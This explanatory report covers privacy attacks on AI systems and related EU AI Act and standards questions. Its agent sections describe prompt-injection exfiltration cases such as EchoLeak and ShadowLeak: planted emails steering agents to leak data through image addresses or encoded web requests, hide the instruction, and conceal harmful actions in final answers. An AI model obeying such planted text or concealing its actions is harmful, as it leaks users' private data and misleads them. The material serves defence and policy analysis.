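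Developers usually train a model with differential privacy by limiting how much any one example can change the weights at each step, then adding random noise to hide what remains of its influence. Limiting each example separately takes more computation, and the noise makes the model less accurate unless the developer uses much larger batches. This is expensive in pretraining, where developers already spend heavily for small improvements. Google's VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter model released in 2025, was pretrained this way, but Google said it performed about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier.

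Differential privacy is more common where the records clearly belong to individuals and the task is narrower. The US Census Bureau used it for the 2020 census, and Google uses it to train models that suggest words on its phone keyboard. The technique can also protect a fine-tuning dataset, which is much smaller than a pretraining dataset and often more sensitive.

Web text creates another difficulty, because the guarantee usually covers a single record. If someone's address appears on 500 pages, removing one page changes little, so a model can satisfy the guarantee and still learn the address from the others.

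Differential privacy also doesn't rule out extraction of text that was easy to predict anyway. In *Beyond Indistinguishability*, the limit on recovering a record is

*p*₁ ≤ e^ε / (e^ε − 1 + 1/*p*₀) + δ,

where *p*₀ is the chance of guessing it without the model. At ε = 1, a one-in-a-million secret could become recoverable with a probability of at most about 2.7 in a million. A familiar phrase with a 50% chance could rise to 73%. The guarantee is therefore much better at protecting an unguessable password that appears in one record than a famous paragraph. In the study's Enron test, private training reduced extraction, but making ε smaller brought limited further gains, especially for 10-token passages.

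### What output filters leave exposed

A provider can check each reply for copied text without changing the weights. Google's filter sometimes returned an empty response when Ahmed and colleagues asked Gemini for more of a book, but they found settings that avoided this. Filters can still stop an ordinary user from receiving a copied passage by accident, and they seem to have lowered some of Gemini's scores in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*. But a filter that looks only for exact matches will miss a passage with a few words changed.

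Filters also don't prevent membership or attribute inference. In membership inference, the attacker supplies the text and looks at the probabilities, so there is no copied reply to block. In attribute inference, the reply might be a single word, such as "diabetes", that appears in millions of harmless documents. A filter can make membership inference easier if it blocks only text from the training data, because the attacker can then conclude from a blocked reply that the text was in that data.

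Filtering a model's outputs does not remove training data stored in its weights. A thief who takes the model can run it without the filter. Whether weights that contain someone's details count as personal data is a separate legal question.

### Stored embeddings

Many companies let a chatbot search their documents by storing a numerical embedding of each passage. When a user asks a question, the software looks for passages whose embeddings are similar to the question's and gives their text to the model. Someone who steals the embeddings may be able to turn them back into text, an attack called embedding inversion.

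The attacker starts with a rough guess at the text, computes its embedding and compares it with the stolen one. A model trained for the purpose then uses the difference to improve the guess, and the process repeats. In 2023, John Morris and colleagues at Cornell used this method to recover 92% of 32-token passages exactly. They also recovered patients' full names from embeddings of clinical notes. Longer passages are harder because the same number of values has to represent more text.

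The method requires both the stolen embeddings and access to the embedding model, which is often available through a public API. The attacker may never interact with the company's chatbot, so this threat differs from tricking an agent into sending out the documents themselves. Adding noise to the embeddings makes inversion harder but can also make search less accurate. Companies should protect embeddings as carefully as the original documents, and delete a document's embeddings when they delete the document.

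## How do AI agents carry private data out through links and tools?

An AI agent is a model that can use tools such as a web browser or a mailbox. It can leak documents that were never in its training data, because it opens them while working for a user. Attackers mainly steal them through indirect prompt injection, in which the agent follows an attacker's planted instructions as though the user had written them.

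### Three abilities that are dangerous together

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists three abilities that together make this theft possible: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside world. Removing any one of them helps a lot. An assistant that reads private mail but can't contact anyone has no way to send it out, and a browsing agent with no private data has little worth stealing. But people want assistants that read their mail, look things up and act on the results, which requires all three.

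The software around the model joins the user's request, emails and web pages into one sequence of tokens. Willison argues that models can't reliably use an instruction's source to judge how much authority it has.

An agent can send private data out in a web address, an email, a calendar invitation or any other tool call that reaches an outsider. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that a website receives the full address requested and commonly logs it. If an agent adds a customer's name to the end of an address and requests the page, the site's owner can read the name in the log. Images can leak data the same way, because a chat window may request an image automatically to display it. The user may not notice the leak, since the visible reply may still be a good summary of their mail.

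### EchoLeak

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read an employee's emails and files. Researchers at Aim Security found it in January 2025 and built a working demonstration. The flaw exposed anything Copilot could retrieve for that employee.

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes an attack on Copilot. The attacker sends an employee an ordinary-looking email that contains instructions for Copilot. Later, the employee asks Copilot a question, and Copilot retrieves the email along with internal documents. Following the instructions, it includes an image in its answer, with details from the documents in the image's address. When the chat window requests the image, the request carries those details outside the company. Researchers call the attack "zero-click" because the employee doesn't have to open the email or click anything, though they do have to use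 Copilot.

Microsoft had defences at three points, and the attack got past all of them. A classifier for planted instructions missed an email phrased as a normal business request. A filter that removed outside links from Copilot's answers missed links written in a less common format. The chat window loaded images only from approved domains, but one approved Microsoft Teams service fetched other addresses on request and so passed the data on. The email also included an instruction telling Copilot not to mention it, and the employee would have seen at most a broken image.

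Microsoft deployed a fix on its own servers in May 2025, and customers didn't have to do anything. The flaw became public on June 11 as CVE-2025-32711, its number in the standard catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited it against customers. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5.

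Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection taking data out of a production AI system. That claim seems too strong, because *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a February 2024 attack on the same product, in which a phishing email made Copilot search the inbox and hide what it found in a link. The user had to click the link. Microsoft fixed the flaw that July.

### ShadowLeak

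The ShadowLeak attack targeted Deep Research, a ChatGPT agent that spends several minutes gathering material for a report. The agent can search a user's Gmail messages if the user connects the account. Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes how the security company's researchers used a single email with hidden text to make the agent send out an employee's name and address, which it had found in another message. The user had to ask for research on the mailbox, but after that the theft needed no click or approval.

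The agent sent the data by opening a web address with its own browsing tool, which ran on OpenAI's servers. The request never passed through the user's computer or employer's network, so a company firewall could not inspect it. Radware says the same method would work through other connected services, such as Google Drive or Outlook, but demonstrated it only with Gmail.

The agent recognised and refused the researchers' early attempts. They made progress partly because it displayed some of its reasoning, which helped them work out what each layer of protection checked. This is a security reason to hide reasoning traces, in addition to the commercial one. Eventually they got the agent to encode the personal details before sending them, so the layer that handled web requests received only a harmless-looking string.

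Radware reports that the final version worked every time in repeated tests. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces an email from the same attack and reports that it worked 50% of the time, which would still be often enough to be useful to a thief. The companies may have tested different versions, since Radware had several. Neither says how many trials it ran.

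Radware reported the flaw on June 18, 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August without telling the researchers, then acknowledged it and marked it as resolved on September 3. The case was a demonstration and is not evidence that criminals used the method.

### Later cases

Researchers have kept finding similar flaws. Radware found another in ChatGPT, called ZombieAgent, which used the agent's memory and connected services. OpenAI patched it in December 2025. VentureBeat reported that, days after Anthropic launched Claude Cowork, researchers at the security company PromptArmor found a way to steal confidential files from a folder that a user had connected to it. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four research teams broke AI agents within ten days in July 2026, including Anthropic's browser agent, Claude for Chrome. *Grok chat history leak* (Adversa AI, 2026) describes an attack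 that exposed users' full chat histories without a click.

*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Zscaler had found live websites with hidden text meant to steer agents into making cryptocurrency payments. A month later, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for such attacks.

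There is much less evidence of actual victims. OECD's *ZombieAgent Vulnerability Enables Data Theft and Account Takeover in ChatGPT* (2026) states that data thefts occurred before the patch, but that summary is labeled "AI generated", so it is weak evidence unless a better source confirms it.

An agent may also expose sensitive information when nobody attacks it, simply while carrying out a harmless request, as Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, a joint project of the Korean and Singaporean AI safety institutes.

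### How often do the attacks work?

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition, run by the security company Gray Swan, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models. An attack succeeded if it made the agent take a harmful action and, in nearly all scenarios, give a final answer that concealed it. The success rate was about 3% overall and ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

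A persistent attacker can succeed even when each attempt is unlikely to work. Opus 4.5 failed at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios, and Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in all 37. But unlike most criminals, the competitors could read the conversation and knew exactly which action they needed to trigger. The harmful actions also included some other than data theft, such as inserting a backdoor into a program.

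The table gives more recent results. The Gray Swan columns show how often at least one of 15 attempts succeeded when the attempts used attacks collected in such competitions. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* tests agents on long office tasks and includes attacks with other goals, such as ransomware.

| Model | Gray Swan, July 2026 | Gray Swan, September 2026 | FrontierBreach, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
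| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | – | 10.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | – | – | 10.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 27.0% | 33.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 8.5% | 7.6% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | – | – | 2.4% |
| Grok 4.5 | – | – | 91.4% |

The July figures appear in Schneier's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), and the September figures in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol scored 20.0% in one and 27.0% in the other, probably because the sets of attacks differed, so Opus 5's 2.0% and Astra's 8.5% don't prove that Opus 5 is four times as resistant. Astra did slightly better than Opus 5 on FrontierBreach, but the margins of error were about four percentage points, so the difference could easily be chance.

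The Decoder reported that attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 of Anthropic's test scenarios. Even if 2% of all such scenarios were vulnerable, a random sample of 129 would include none of them about 7% of the time.

Even a small success rate matters because sending many emails costs little. On the July test, a single attempt against Opus 5 worked 0.2% of the time. At that rate, an attacker whose emails reached 100,000 agents would succeed against about 200 of them. The real number could be much lower, since the benchmark uses attacks that had already worked on at least one model.

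### Why a filter on the final answer misses the theft

A filter that reads only the agent's final answer would not have stopped ShadowLeak, because the agent sent the data while doing the research and its report didn't need to contain any of it. EchoLeak is a partial exception. The stolen details were in Copilot's answer, inside an image address that the user wouldn't normally see, and a better filter could have removed the address before the chat window requested it.

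Dziemian and colleagues' results suggest how often an agent's final answer reveals the attack. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts. In about 53% of those cases, its final answer also passed the check, which usually meant that it had hidden the attack. The share was 24% for Opus 4.5, which rarely took the action. A filter on the final answer might have detected signs of the attack in the remaining cases, but only after the agent had acted.

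To stop the theft, software has to inspect each tool call before it runs. This can still fail if the software only looks for names or addresses in plain text, because attackers can encode the data, as ShadowLeak showed. Agents often keep logs of their tool calls that users could read, but Dziemian and colleagues consider them too long and complicated for people to check effectively. Regulation has also been slow to catch up with agents. Zhang and Maharjan (2026) report in *Security, privacy, and agentic AI in a regulatory view* that EU regulatory documents first formally mentioned agents in October 2025.

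### Blocking outbound addresses

The simplest defence is to remove the channel. Amazon stopped its business assistant, Amazon Q, from displaying clickable links after researchers showed that the links could leak data. This change also made legitimate sources less convenient to open.

A list of trusted websites is less restrictive but less reliable. EchoLeak bypassed one such list through an approved Microsoft service, and OpenAI notes that many legitimate sites redirect visitors elsewhere. Strict lists also produce frequent warnings, which can train people to click through without reading them.

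OpenAI instead checks the exact address. A crawler with no access to users' conversations records addresses that are already public. The agent can open these automatically, because an address that existed before the conversation is unlikely to contain the user's secrets. For any other address, the agent has to look for an alternative or the user sees a warning. This probably inconveniences people who work with private sharing links or newly published pages. OpenAI's announcement gives no figures for how many leaks the check stops or how many harmless links it flags. The check also covers only data in the address itself, so an agent that can send email needs other protection.

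### Separating instructions from data

Reddy and Gujral recommend marking outside text with labels and telling the model never to obey anything inside them. This takes little effort, but it still relies on the model to follow the rule. They also say Microsoft reportedly added options to keep outside emails out of Copilot's context in some situations. That is a firmer boundary, but Copilot's answers may then leave out something a customer or supplier wrote.

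A stricter design keeps untrusted text away from the part of the system that chooses actions. Suppose a user asks an assistant to add today's meeting invitations to a calendar. One model plans the steps before the system opens any mail. A second model reads the messages, but it has no tools and can return only dates, times and titles. An instruction planted in a message might create a false meeting, but it can't add a step that opens an attacker's website.

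This design struggles when the user wants the agent to follow instructions in what it reads. If the request is "do what Anna asks in her email", the plan depends on the untrusted text. Dziemian and colleagues call for designs of this general kind because some attacks needed only small changes to work across many models and scenarios. They didn't measure how well these designs work or how many ordinary tasks these designs prevent.

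### Asking the user

OpenAI tested a policy that tells its agents when to stop and ask for approval. The tests used realistic workplace software, with ambiguous requests and complicated permissions instead of planted instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of data exfiltration fell from 14.1% to 8.8% with the policy. The policy made no clear difference for the newer GPT-6 Astra, whose rate was 4.3% without it and 4.5% with it.

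A policy like this is only another instruction to the model, so an attacker can try to persuade the model not to follow it. ShadowLeak's email, for example, repeatedly claimed that the agent already had full authorisation. A check by separate software is harder to manipulate this way. OpenAI's Safe Url checks whether anything the agent is about to send to a third party contains information from the conversation. If so, it either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation or blocks the transfer. These checks cause interruptions, and an agent working overnight may have nobody to ask.

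### Training models to resist

Training is the least intrusive defence for users. OpenAI trained Astra against an automated attacker called GPT-Red. On tests using GPT-Red's indirect attacks, Astra failed 0.21% of the time, compared with 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an 18-fold improvement. On Gray Swan's test, the improvement was about threefold, from 27.0% to 8.5%. The tests use different scoring, but a model may well do better against the kind of attacker it was trained against.

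Training can also make a model too suspicious, so that it ignores instructions in a document even when the user wants it to follow them. Training also can't guarantee protection against prompt injection, which OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder.

OpenAI also tries to limit the damage when an attack succeeds. It compares an agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds and will sometimes be lied to. The employer trains the worker to spot lies, but also caps the refunds. Similarly, a mail assistant could be allowed to read every message but write only to people the user has already contacted. It would then need permission to answer a new customer.

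## Does the EU AI Act's security requirement cover theft that alters nothing?

The Act's security requirement probably covers theft that alters nothing, provided the Act classes the target as a high-risk AI system and the theft could harm people. But most of the services that researchers have attacked are not high-risk, so the limit to high-risk systems excludes more thefts than the Act's wording about alteration does.

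The European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024. Its strictest technical requirements apply to high-risk systems, which include software for choosing job applicants, scoring people's credit and triaging emergency patients, and safety-related AI in products such as medical devices. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. The security duties fall on the provider, the company that puts the system or model on the market. They don't punish the thief, so the question is whether a provider has to defend against theft that alters nothing.

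### The wording of Article 15

The European Commission's *Article 15* page reproduces the requirement in full. Paragraph 5 first requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties "to alter their use, outputs or performance" by exploiting weaknesses in the system. It then requires security measures that suit the circumstances and the risks. For attacks specific to AI, providers must include, "where appropriate", measures against poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, "confidentiality attacks" and model flaws.

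The Act doesn't define "confidentiality attacks". A lawyer could argue either that the sentence about alteration limits the whole duty, or that the list of attacks extends the duty beyond alteration. The argument that the duty doesn't cover theft has four premises: copying alters nothing, a paying customer may be authorised, a normal query may exploit no vulnerability, and the Act protects people rather than trade secrets.

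### Copying alters nothing

On the narrow reading of Article 15, copying a model matters only as preparation for a later attack, such as finding inputs that fool the model, because copying leaves the original unchanged. The provider would have to guard against theft for that reason, but Article 15 would not otherwise require it to keep the model or its training data secret.

This reading doesn't fit recital 76, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the Act's articles. In the online edition at artificialintelligenceact.eu, the recital covers attempts to alter AI systems or "compromise their security properties", and it gives membership inference as an example. Membership inference can reveal that a patient's record was in the training data, but knowing this doesn't help anyone change the model's answers. The example would be out of place if the duty covered only alteration and preparation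 for it.

The drafting history also favours a broader reading. The Commission's 2021 proposal contained a similar sentence about alteration but didn't mention confidentiality attacks. The European Parliament added a reference to them in 2023, and it stayed in the final law.

Article 15(1) also requires an appropriate level of cybersecurity throughout a system's life, and it doesn't mention alteration. The AI Act doesn't define cybersecurity, but the EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019 defines it as the activities needed to protect networks and information systems, their users and "other persons affected by cyber threats". A cyber threat is anything that could damage, disrupt or otherwise harm those systems or people. An eavesdropper who learns which illness a user asked about can harm that user even if the system works normally.

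Under Article 42 of the AI Act, a system certified under a Cybersecurity Act scheme can be presumed to meet Article 15's security requirements, as far as the certificate covers them. Those schemes must aim, among other things, to protect data from unauthorised access and disclosure.

Article 15(5) is more specific than the general definition, and lawyers usually give priority to the more specific provision, so the definition doesn't settle the matter. The European Commission's *Recital 77* page also gives the narrow reading some support. The recital covers systems that comply through the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products. It calls for an assessment of attempts to alter a system's "use, behaviour or performance", but omits the phrase about security properties that appears in recital 76. The omission is weak evidence, because the recital also calls for an assessment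 of risks to fundamental rights, which include privacy.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) has since added the Cyber Resilience Act route to the AI Act. Under this route, a high-risk system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's conditions counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. The Cyber Resilience Act requires products to protect the confidentiality of the data they store, send or process. A provider who takes this route therefore has to protect confidentiality, however "alter" in Article 15 is interpreted.

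### A paying customer may be authorised

The Act's sentence on alteration covers only unauthorised third parties, so a literal reading would exclude some of the most likely thieves. A customer who pays for an API and sends valid requests has permission to use it. An employee who copies the weights may not be a third party, and RAND's specialists regarded insiders as a significant risk.

The article's list of attacks is not limited to those by people who lack permission to submit inputs. It includes inputs designed to make a model err, which ordinary users can submit. For example, a job applicant who hides text in a CV to mislead a screening system is allowed to submit a CV. If such permission put an attacker outside the article, the duty to resist misleading inputs would cover very little.

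Permission to use a service for one purpose also doesn't imply permission to use it for another. OpenAI, for example, bans customers from using its outputs to build imitation frontier models. But if every breach of a company's terms made the customer "unauthorised", companies could change the scope of a public legal duty by rewriting their terms. An academic who tested a model for leaks might then become an unauthorised third party. A court would probably look for something more, such as a false identity or a way around a technical restriction.

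### A normal query may exploit no vulnerability

The attacker who worked out the three numbers in the lender's credit model sent only valid requests, and the API worked as designed. The lender could therefore argue that the attacker exploited no vulnerability.

*Cybersecurity Aspects of Artificial Intelligence*, a training text for data protection officers, uses a broader definition of vulnerability. It includes insecure design choices as a source of vulnerabilities, and one of its AI examples is the exposure of sensitive data through model inversion, the reconstruction of facts about the training data from a model's responses. By that definition, returning a probability to four decimal places when customers need only a yes or no could be a vulnerability. Providers have sometimes treated such features as security problems. OpenAI and Google, for example, changed their APIs after Carlini and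 colleagues' warning.

But an answer can't be a vulnerability merely because somebody might learn from it. A model has to answer questions to be useful, and distillation needs only answers. The premise is therefore more convincing for distillation than for attacks that solve for weights or identify training records.

### The Act protects people, not trade secrets

Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) explain in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* that one of the Act's main aims is to protect health, safety and fundamental rights from the harmful effects of AI systems. Losing a trade secret may cost a company a lot of money without harming anyone's health or rights.

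Many thefts do harm people, however. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects private life and personal data, so preventing an attack that reveals a patient's diagnosis falls within the Act's aims. Stealing a model can also endanger people if it helps someone defeat a safety system.

The Charter also protects intellectual property, so a company might argue that stealing its model violates a fundamental right. That argument seems weak, because it would turn almost every commercial loss into a fundamental-rights issue under a law that is mainly about the harm AI systems do to people. The premise holds up well for purely commercial theft. Lawmakers may have given such theft less attention because companies already have a strong financial reason to prevent it.

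### How much weight do recitals carry?

The argument for broad coverage relies heavily on recital 76. Recitals aren't binding on their own, but authorities and courts use them to interpret the articles, as *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* explains. The EU's Court of Justice has held that a recital can't justify an interpretation clearly contrary to an article's wording.

Recital 76 therefore can't make "alter" mean "copy". But it can help explain "confidentiality attacks", because the article doesn't define that term or contradict the recital's example of membership inference. The recital would be much less useful if the article didn't contain the words "confidentiality attacks".

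### What "where appropriate" requires

A provider must include measures against a listed attack if they are appropriate, so "where appropriate" doesn't make the protection optional. Paragraph 5 requires security measures to suit the circumstances and the risks.

Suppose one company sells a system that ranks job applicants, trained entirely on invented CVs, and another sells a system that detects a rare disease, trained on scans of patients who have it. Membership inference against the recruitment system would reveal nothing about a real person, so its provider could reasonably do without a defence. The same attack on the medical system could reveal a patient's diagnosis, so its provider would need a very good reason not to defend against it.

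The provider first judges what level of security is appropriate, and an authority may later disagree. Until harmonised standards fill in the details, the provider can't be sure how much protection is enough. A successful attack doesn't prove that the provider violated the Act, because the Act requires an appropriate level of security rather than perfect security.

### How scholars and engineers read the requirement

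*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) seems at first to support the narrow reading. It summarizes the robustness and cybersecurity requirements as resilience against performance disruptions. That summary would appear to exclude copying a model's weights, because copying them does not disrupt the model's performance.

In their detailed analysis, they interpret Article 15(5) more broadly, as also protecting confidentiality, including that of a model's weights. They draw on the Cybersecurity Act's definition. The summary is probably narrower because it covers two requirements at once. Robustness, in Article 15(4), concerns errors, faults and inconsistencies, while Article 15(5) concerns attackers. Both kinds of problem can disrupt performance, so the summary describes that shared effect. It is a poor guide to confidentiality, and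 anyone who cites it as evidence of a gap should also cite the detailed analysis.

Nolte, Rateike and Finck also read the requirement as demanding appropriate rather than absolute security, and as covering only risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. On this reading, a provider has to protect a model's weights if losing them could endanger people or their rights, but their commercial value alone wouldn't be enough.

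Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues (2026), in *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources*, used a different method. They divided Articles 9 to 15 into 87 requirements and derived 40 AI-specific risks from them. Their list has a separate entry for confidentiality attacks, alongside data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial inputs and model flaws. They point out that Article 9 requires providers to identify all known and foreseeable risks, so the 40 are a minimum.

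The four people who classified the requirements worked in AI engineering and research at the same institution, so their list is better evidence of how companies might implement the Act than of how a court would interpret it. The European Commission's web page also summarizes Article 15, and its summary lists "confidentiality breaches" among the attacks that providers should prevent, but the page states that its summaries are not legally binding.

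The broad reading seems clearly better for attacks that expose personal data. The narrow reading is hard to reconcile with the words "confidentiality attacks", the example in recital 76 and the general duty in Article 15(1). Courts haven't had to choose between them, because Article 15 doesn't apply yet.

### Theft of general-purpose models

The Act's security rule for the most powerful general-purpose models is not limited to attacks that alter something. *Article 55*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers of models with systemic risk to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. Systemic risk is the risk of large-scale harm, for example to public health or security, from the capabilities of the most advanced models.

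Recital 115, in the text reproduced by the German data protection company DATUREX, lists accidental leakage, unauthorised access and "model theft" among the matters providers should consider. It suggests securing weights, algorithms, servers and data sets. According to the European Commission's *Recital 114* page, the security duty applies whether the provider offers the model by itself or inside another product.

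The requirement still doesn't cover every kind of theft. Recital 115 links the protection to systemic risks, so the main purpose is to keep dangerous capabilities from people who would misuse them. Article 55(1)(d) covers the model and its infrastructure but doesn't mention users' conversations.

It also leaves out most models. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. A common estimate multiplies the number of active parameters by the number of training tokens and then by 6. DeepSeek's original V3 used 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives

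6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations,

or about a third of the threshold. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold if it is capable enough, so this calculation doesn't settle V3's status. But it shows that the presumption can miss a model that many people would regard as powerful.

Nolte, Rateike and Finck note that general-purpose models without systemic risk are exempt from this security duty. Such a model falls under neither Article 15 nor Article 55(1)(d) unless someone builds it into a high-risk system. Punzi and colleagues explain that even then, the company that builds the system is responsible for its compliance. That company may know little about the model's security and have no control over the API through which others can query the model.

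Article 15 also applies only to high-risk systems, which leaves out many ordinary ones. The Act treats credit scoring as high-risk but exempts systems that detect financial fraud. The bank in the earlier example could therefore have its fraud-detection model stolen without Article 15 applying, even if a court read "confidentiality attacks" as broadly as possible.

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) points out that most AI agents count as AI systems but are not necessarily high-risk. The EchoLeak attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot would have met even the narrow test, because a planted email altered what the assistant did. But an assistant for general office work is not normally a high-risk system. Article 55 would not fit well either, because the attack depended heavily on flaws in the filters and chat window around the model.

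### Which duties apply now?

As of December 2026, Article 55 applies, but Article 15 does not yet. The European Union's amending regulation, in force since July 27, 2026, did not change the wording of either article but postponed the high-risk requirements, which include Article 15. According to its recitals, the reason was delays in preparing technical standards and appointing national authorities.

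| Duty | Original start date | Current start date |
|---|---|---|
| Article 55, for models that came onto the market from August 2, 2025 | August 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
| Article 55, for models already on the market before then | August 2, 2027 | Unchanged |
| Article 15, for uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| Article 15, for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

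These are delays of 16 and 12 months. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the amendments, the amendments rolled back nothing already in force. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has also had the power to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Some high-risk systems may never have to meet Article 15. If a company lawfully put a system on the market before the start date, the requirements apply only if it later changes the design significantly. Putting one unit on the market before that date is enough to exempt later units of the same design. A recruitment system that first went on sale in November 2027 could stay on the market indefinitely without the protection the article requires. This might discourage a company from redesigning a vulnerable system, because a significant change would make the system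 subject to all the high-risk requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design doesn't change.

The Commission can also limit Article 15's requirements for some Annex I products if other EU product law already protects people at least as well. It has until August 2, 2027 to specify which products qualify.

### Four test cases

Suppose all these duties already applied and a customer computed a model's projection layer through a general-purpose API, as Carlini and colleagues did with OpenAI's ada and babbage. Article 15 would not cover this, because a general-purpose API is not in itself a high-risk system. If a recruitment company had built a product on one of those models, the company would be responsible for the product's security, but only OpenAI could fix the API.

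Article 55 would suit this case better, since the attacker obtains actual weights, but ada and babbage are far too small to reach the threshold. Even for a frontier model, losing one layer seems unlikely to create a systemic risk. A regulator might still expect an easy precaution, such as limiting log probabilities.

Article 15 probably does require protection against theft of the lender's three-number model, even on the narrow reading. Credit scoring is high-risk, and the attacker obtains the whole model. They can then prepare misleading inputs by calculating which false answers would turn a refusal into an approval.

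Suppose a rival distils a model through hundreds of accounts opened under false names. The false names make it easy to call the rival an unauthorised third party, but it's harder to show that the rival took anything confidential, because the service would have given any customer the same answers. If the target is a high-risk recruitment system, the loss is also mainly commercial. Article 15 therefore probably requires the provider to do little or nothing to prevent this kind of extraction.

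For a frontier model, a regulator has a stronger basis in the text, because recital 115 refers to unauthorised access and model theft. The argument is stronger if the copy has dangerous abilities without the original's safeguards, a risk that Anthropic has warned about. But the recital's suggestions concern weights, algorithms, servers and data sets, and a distiller doesn't need to break into any of these. A regulator could reasonably expect a provider to check identities and look for coordinated accounts, but a duty to prevent distillation altogether would go well beyond the text.

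In the third case, an eavesdropper works out the topic of a conversation from the sizes of encrypted packets. The eavesdropper is clearly unauthorised and alters nothing. *Cybersecurity Aspects of Artificial Intelligence* classes monitoring a system as a passive attack. Recital 76 refers to weaknesses in the underlying infrastructure as well as in the model. On the broad reading, this is a confidentiality attack.

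For an ordinary chatbot, probably neither article covers the leak, because Article 15 doesn't apply and Article 55 protects the model rather than what people say to it. If a chatbot triages emergency patients by asking about their symptoms, the system is high-risk, so Article 15 applies, and the topic of a conversation may reveal a patient's illness. Adding random padding to each packet adds fairly little overhead, so a provider would struggle to argue that this defence was inappropriate.

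The fourth case is the clearest. A researcher shows that a patient's record was in the training data of a high-risk medical system. The system's answers stay the same, but recital 76 gives this attack, membership inference, as an example, and exposing health information affects a fundamental right. If everyone in the training data had the same disease, the provider should at least test for membership inference and reduce the leak. A weaker defence might be appropriate if the data covered all of a hospital's patients, because membership would then reveal much less.

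The amended Act also has a more explicit confidentiality rule, in Article 4a, which already applies. Developers may sometimes use sensitive data, such as health records, to find and correct bias, but they must not let other parties access it. The rule protects the records themselves, so it's uncertain whether someone who learns only that a record was present has "accessed" it. The rule also covers only data that developers process to find and correct bias. If the patient's record was in a general chatbot's training data for another reason, neither Article 4a nor Article 15 would help, and the patient would have to rely on data protection law.

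## Do technical standards and codes test for these leaks?

Most of the main standards and codes name model extraction and attacks on training data but are much vaguer about how to test for them. China's rules set the clearest numerical pass marks, which apply to the content a model generates.

### Why a standard matters

Article 15 of the AI Act requires an appropriate level of security, which gives engineers little guidance. A technical standard can specify which attacks to consider, what to test and what to document. It also has legal force if the EU's Official Journal lists it as a harmonised standard for the Act. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief from the European Commission's research service, the JRC, explains that systems built to such a standard are presumed to conform to the Act. The Commission's request for the standards limits this presumption to the requirements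 that each standard covers.

If a company sells recruitment software that follows a harmonised security standard and a researcher copies the model through its API, an authority would presume that the company had complied with the legal security requirements and would have to show otherwise. A company can comply without following the standard, but then it has to show that its security is appropriate.

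The EU AI Act has only one harmonised standard so far. It covers quality management, meaning how a provider organises and documents its work, and took effect on October 14, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The standards bodies missed the April and August 2025 deadlines for the full set, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

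### The European draft

The draft standard for Article 15(5) is prEN 18282. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC sent it out for comment in May 2026, and the German comment period ended on July 15, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). The catalogue entry for CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* lists January 12, 2027 as the planned publication date. The quality management standard took about three months from adoption to legal effect. At that pace, prEN 18282 would take effect in April 2027, more than seven months before Article 15 starts to apply to recruitment and credit scoring.

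The CEN-CENELEC draft *Artificial intelligence* (2026) defines "confidentiality attack", which the Act does not. The term covers attacks that extract, infer or reconstruct sensitive information about training data, model parameters or "proprietary system behaviour", including system prompts. A note lists model inversion, membership inference and model extraction. A provider who follows this draft can't ignore theft on the grounds that copying doesn't alter the system. The reference to proprietary behaviour may be broad enough to cover distillation.

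The draft doesn't completely remove the ambiguity in the Act, though. Its introduction still describes the aim as resilience against attempts to alter a system's use, outputs or performance. A standard also can't extend the law, so a court could decide that Article 15 requires less than the draft does.

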